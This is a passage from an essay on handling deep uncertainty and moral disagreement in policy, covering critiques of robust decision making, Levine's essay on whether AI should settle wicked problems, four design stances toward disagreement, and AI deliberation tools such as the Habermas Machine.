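One objection to minimising the largest regret is that it gives extreme futures a great deal of influence, and somebody has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. In the research-spending example, the modellers would probably have recommended spending less if they had left out the most populous scenario.

Which plans pass also depends on what counts as "reasonably well". If the relief agency tolerates a regret of 10, only the switching plan passes. If it tolerates 30, the convoys pass too, and if it tolerates only 5, no plan passes. Mogensen and Thorstad's *Tough enough?* (2022) points out that RAND's researchers give no details on what counts as a small regret and presumably leave this to whoever uses the method. Choosing the threshold therefore requires the value judgement that the method seemed to avoid.

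Mogensen and Thorstad also suspect that the method relies on hidden probabilities. Suppose the agency's modellers write nine scenarios in which traders come and one in which they stay away, and cash grants do best in the first nine. Taking this 90 percent as a measure of support for cash grants treats all ten scenarios as equally likely. It therefore assumes a 90 percent chance that traders will come, although the modellers chose this method because they didn't know the chance. Mogensen and Thorstad consider some ways around this problem but find it hard to avoid when the analyst is counting possible futures, since exactly one of them will happen.

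They do partly defend looking for satisfactory plans instead of counting how often each plan comes first. They compare it to approval voting, in which voters may support every candidate they find acceptable. Suppose 60 percent of voters want to fight climate change with a mixture of taxes and subsidies, and 40 percent want taxes alone. If the ballot lists two versions of the mixture and each voter has one vote, the 60 percent may split evenly between them, and taxes alone will win. Under approval voting, most supporters of one mixture would presumably approve of the other too. Likewise, a good plan shouldn't lose just because the analyst listed a close variant of it.

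Defenders of robust decision making can accept that it needs value judgements. In a 2006 paper that Mogensen and Thorstad quote, Lempert and colleagues wrote that the method "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few key trade-offs for decision-makers to consider. They had also wanted people with a stake in the decision to take part, so that they could ask the analysts to add any important future or value they thought was missing. This is a good reply, because a threshold of 10 that everyone can see and dispute is better than one hidden in a computer program. But people can dispute it only if they take part, and in the 2003 demonstration a handful of researchers chose all four value measures.

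### Levine on whether AI should decide

AI could take over much of this work, including the choice of scenarios and thresholds. In the essay *Will AI Solve Our Wicked Problems?*, Levine (2026), a scholar of civic life, asks two chatbots whether it should. ChatGPT answered that AI can optimise for values but "cannot choose them in a legitimate way". Claude emphasised that the people involved can't agree on what the problem is. Both implied that AI lacks the standing to resolve such problems.

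Levine considers three views of how people decide questions of value. The first is that values are just wants and feelings. On this view, people should decide together rather than hand the decision to a machine that feels nothing, because it has no wants that should count. But some people want terrible things, and if the aim is to satisfy as many wants as possible, a computer could add them up. The second view is that such questions have right answers, such as whatever produces the most welfare. A machine could then calculate them, possibly with less bias than a person. Levine replies that nobody has settled which method of calculation is correct, and doubts that good moral reasoning works like an algorithm. The third view is that every moral opinion is merely subjective, in which case we might as well roll a die. Levine rejects this because it plainly matters what we do.

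None of these views gives a secure reason for keeping machines out. The chatbots' modest answers don't either, because Levine thinks that if chatbots refuse to resolve wicked problems, it is because their makers have so far told them to. He compares an AI system to a social institution such as a market or a body of law, which takes in huge numbers of human decisions and produces results that no individual chose. Such institutions already deal with disagreements about values, and he expects AI to be able to as well.

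He worries that we will accept an AI's answers because they are instant and cheap and ours are not clearly better. People would then lose decision-making jobs and the intrinsic value of deciding for themselves. This concern applies even if the AI makes no mistakes. If cash and irrigation are both maximal, an AI that picks irrigation isn't wrong, but the province has lost the chance to choose between them.

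The loss depends on who was deciding before. A parliament that stops debating hunger policy gives up something valuable. But herders whose rations depend on a foreign ministry have little power to lose, and some might gladly trade the ministry's judgement for a system that at least let them say what they needed.

### Four ways to treat moral disagreement

van Uffelen, Vermaas and Pesch (2024), in *Dealing with Wicked Problems*, compare four stances that a designer can take when people disagree about what is good. The same stances are open to a policy adviser or to the makers of an AI system.

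| Stance | What the designer does | Applied to hunger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | Looks for a technical fix that avoids the dispute | Breed hardier maize | May overlook what people care about |
| Pragmatist | Serves the client, or adds up individual preferences | Hold a vote on cash or irrigation | Has no answer if people reject the voting rule |
| Unifying | Finds or builds the shared values of a community | Bring villagers together to agree on a plan | Can't settle splits within or between communities |
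| Moralist | Acts on what the designer believes is truly good | Build canals because future people count equally | Others may see it as an imposition |

van Uffelen and colleagues conclude that agnostic, pragmatist and unifying designers can all deal with wicked problems, though not solve them, provided that they keep checking whether people still accept the result and start again when they don't. They think the moralist gets stuck, because a public that rejects the design must be wrong, or else the designer was.

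This is too hard on the moralist. Someone can believe that there is a right answer and that they may have missed it, as a scientist does, and the paper mentions humbler moralists who try to approach the truth by experiment. The other stances also have problems. Arrow's theorem limits what the pragmatist can expect from any voting rule. Van Uffelen and colleagues warn that a designer who is always ready to start again may put off thinking about harm. This matters in food policy because later revisions can't undo deaths from famine.

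### Machines that look for common ground

In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described an AI version of the unifying stance in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that free and equal discussion can lead people to agree. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to run a simulated election, then gives the group the leading drafts to vote on. The members criticise the winner, the system revises it, and they vote again.

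More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The successful statements followed the majority but included minority objections. The machine's advantage was modest, and trained mediators might have done better than the ordinary participants who filled that role. The system didn't check facts, so a group could have agreed on something false.

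Later projects have tried similar ideas outside the laboratory. In *Supernotes* (2025), De, Bakker and colleagues had a language model combine several users' notes on misleading social media posts into one note that people with different views would find helpful. Participants preferred the combined note to the best existing one about three-quarters of the time. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county proposed and voted on ideas for the area's future, and AI tools from Google sorted and summarised the results. More than half of the roughly 4,000 ideas won support from at least 80 percent of those who voted on them. But residents could approve as many ideas as they liked, so the votes don't show which ones they would choose on a limited budget. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), by several of the Habermas Machine's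 designers, considers whether such systems could let far more people deliberate on equal terms, and concludes that much research remains to be done.

### Finding a shared goal or making one

Suppose a nurse gives this year's hunger a weight of 0.7, an agronomist gives it 0.4, and both endorse the statement "We must help the hungry now without neglecting the future." The machine may only have put into words a goal they already shared. The statement doesn't settle whether to fund cash or irrigation, so if their weights haven't changed, they will disagree again over the budget.

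Suppose that after the discussion they set their weights at 0.6 and 0.55, so that both choose cash. If the agronomist changed her weight because she learned how many children would die before the canals were finished, she may have discovered what her own values implied. But if she changed it because she liked her colleagues and was tired of arguing, the discussion created the agreement. The rise of eight percentage points is consistent with either explanation.

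Researchers could test this by forming many groups with the same mixture of opinions, giving them the same facts, and starting each group from a different draft. If nearly all the groups ended up with similar weights, that would be some evidence that they were finding a goal their members already shared. If the final weights depended on the starting draft, the machine would have shaped the goal, which is a kind of agenda-setting power, like deciding which two policies parliament votes on first.

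A goal that people create together can still be legitimate. Business partners create the terms of their contract, and those terms bind them because they agreed to them freely. Likewise, the people a hunger policy affects must be able to take part, see how the system chooses its drafts, reject the result, and reopen the question if the policy fails. The Habermas Machine leaves the final vote to its participants, which partly answers Levine's worry. But a statement endorsed only by donors in London and Washington commits only those donors, not the herders who will live with the policy.
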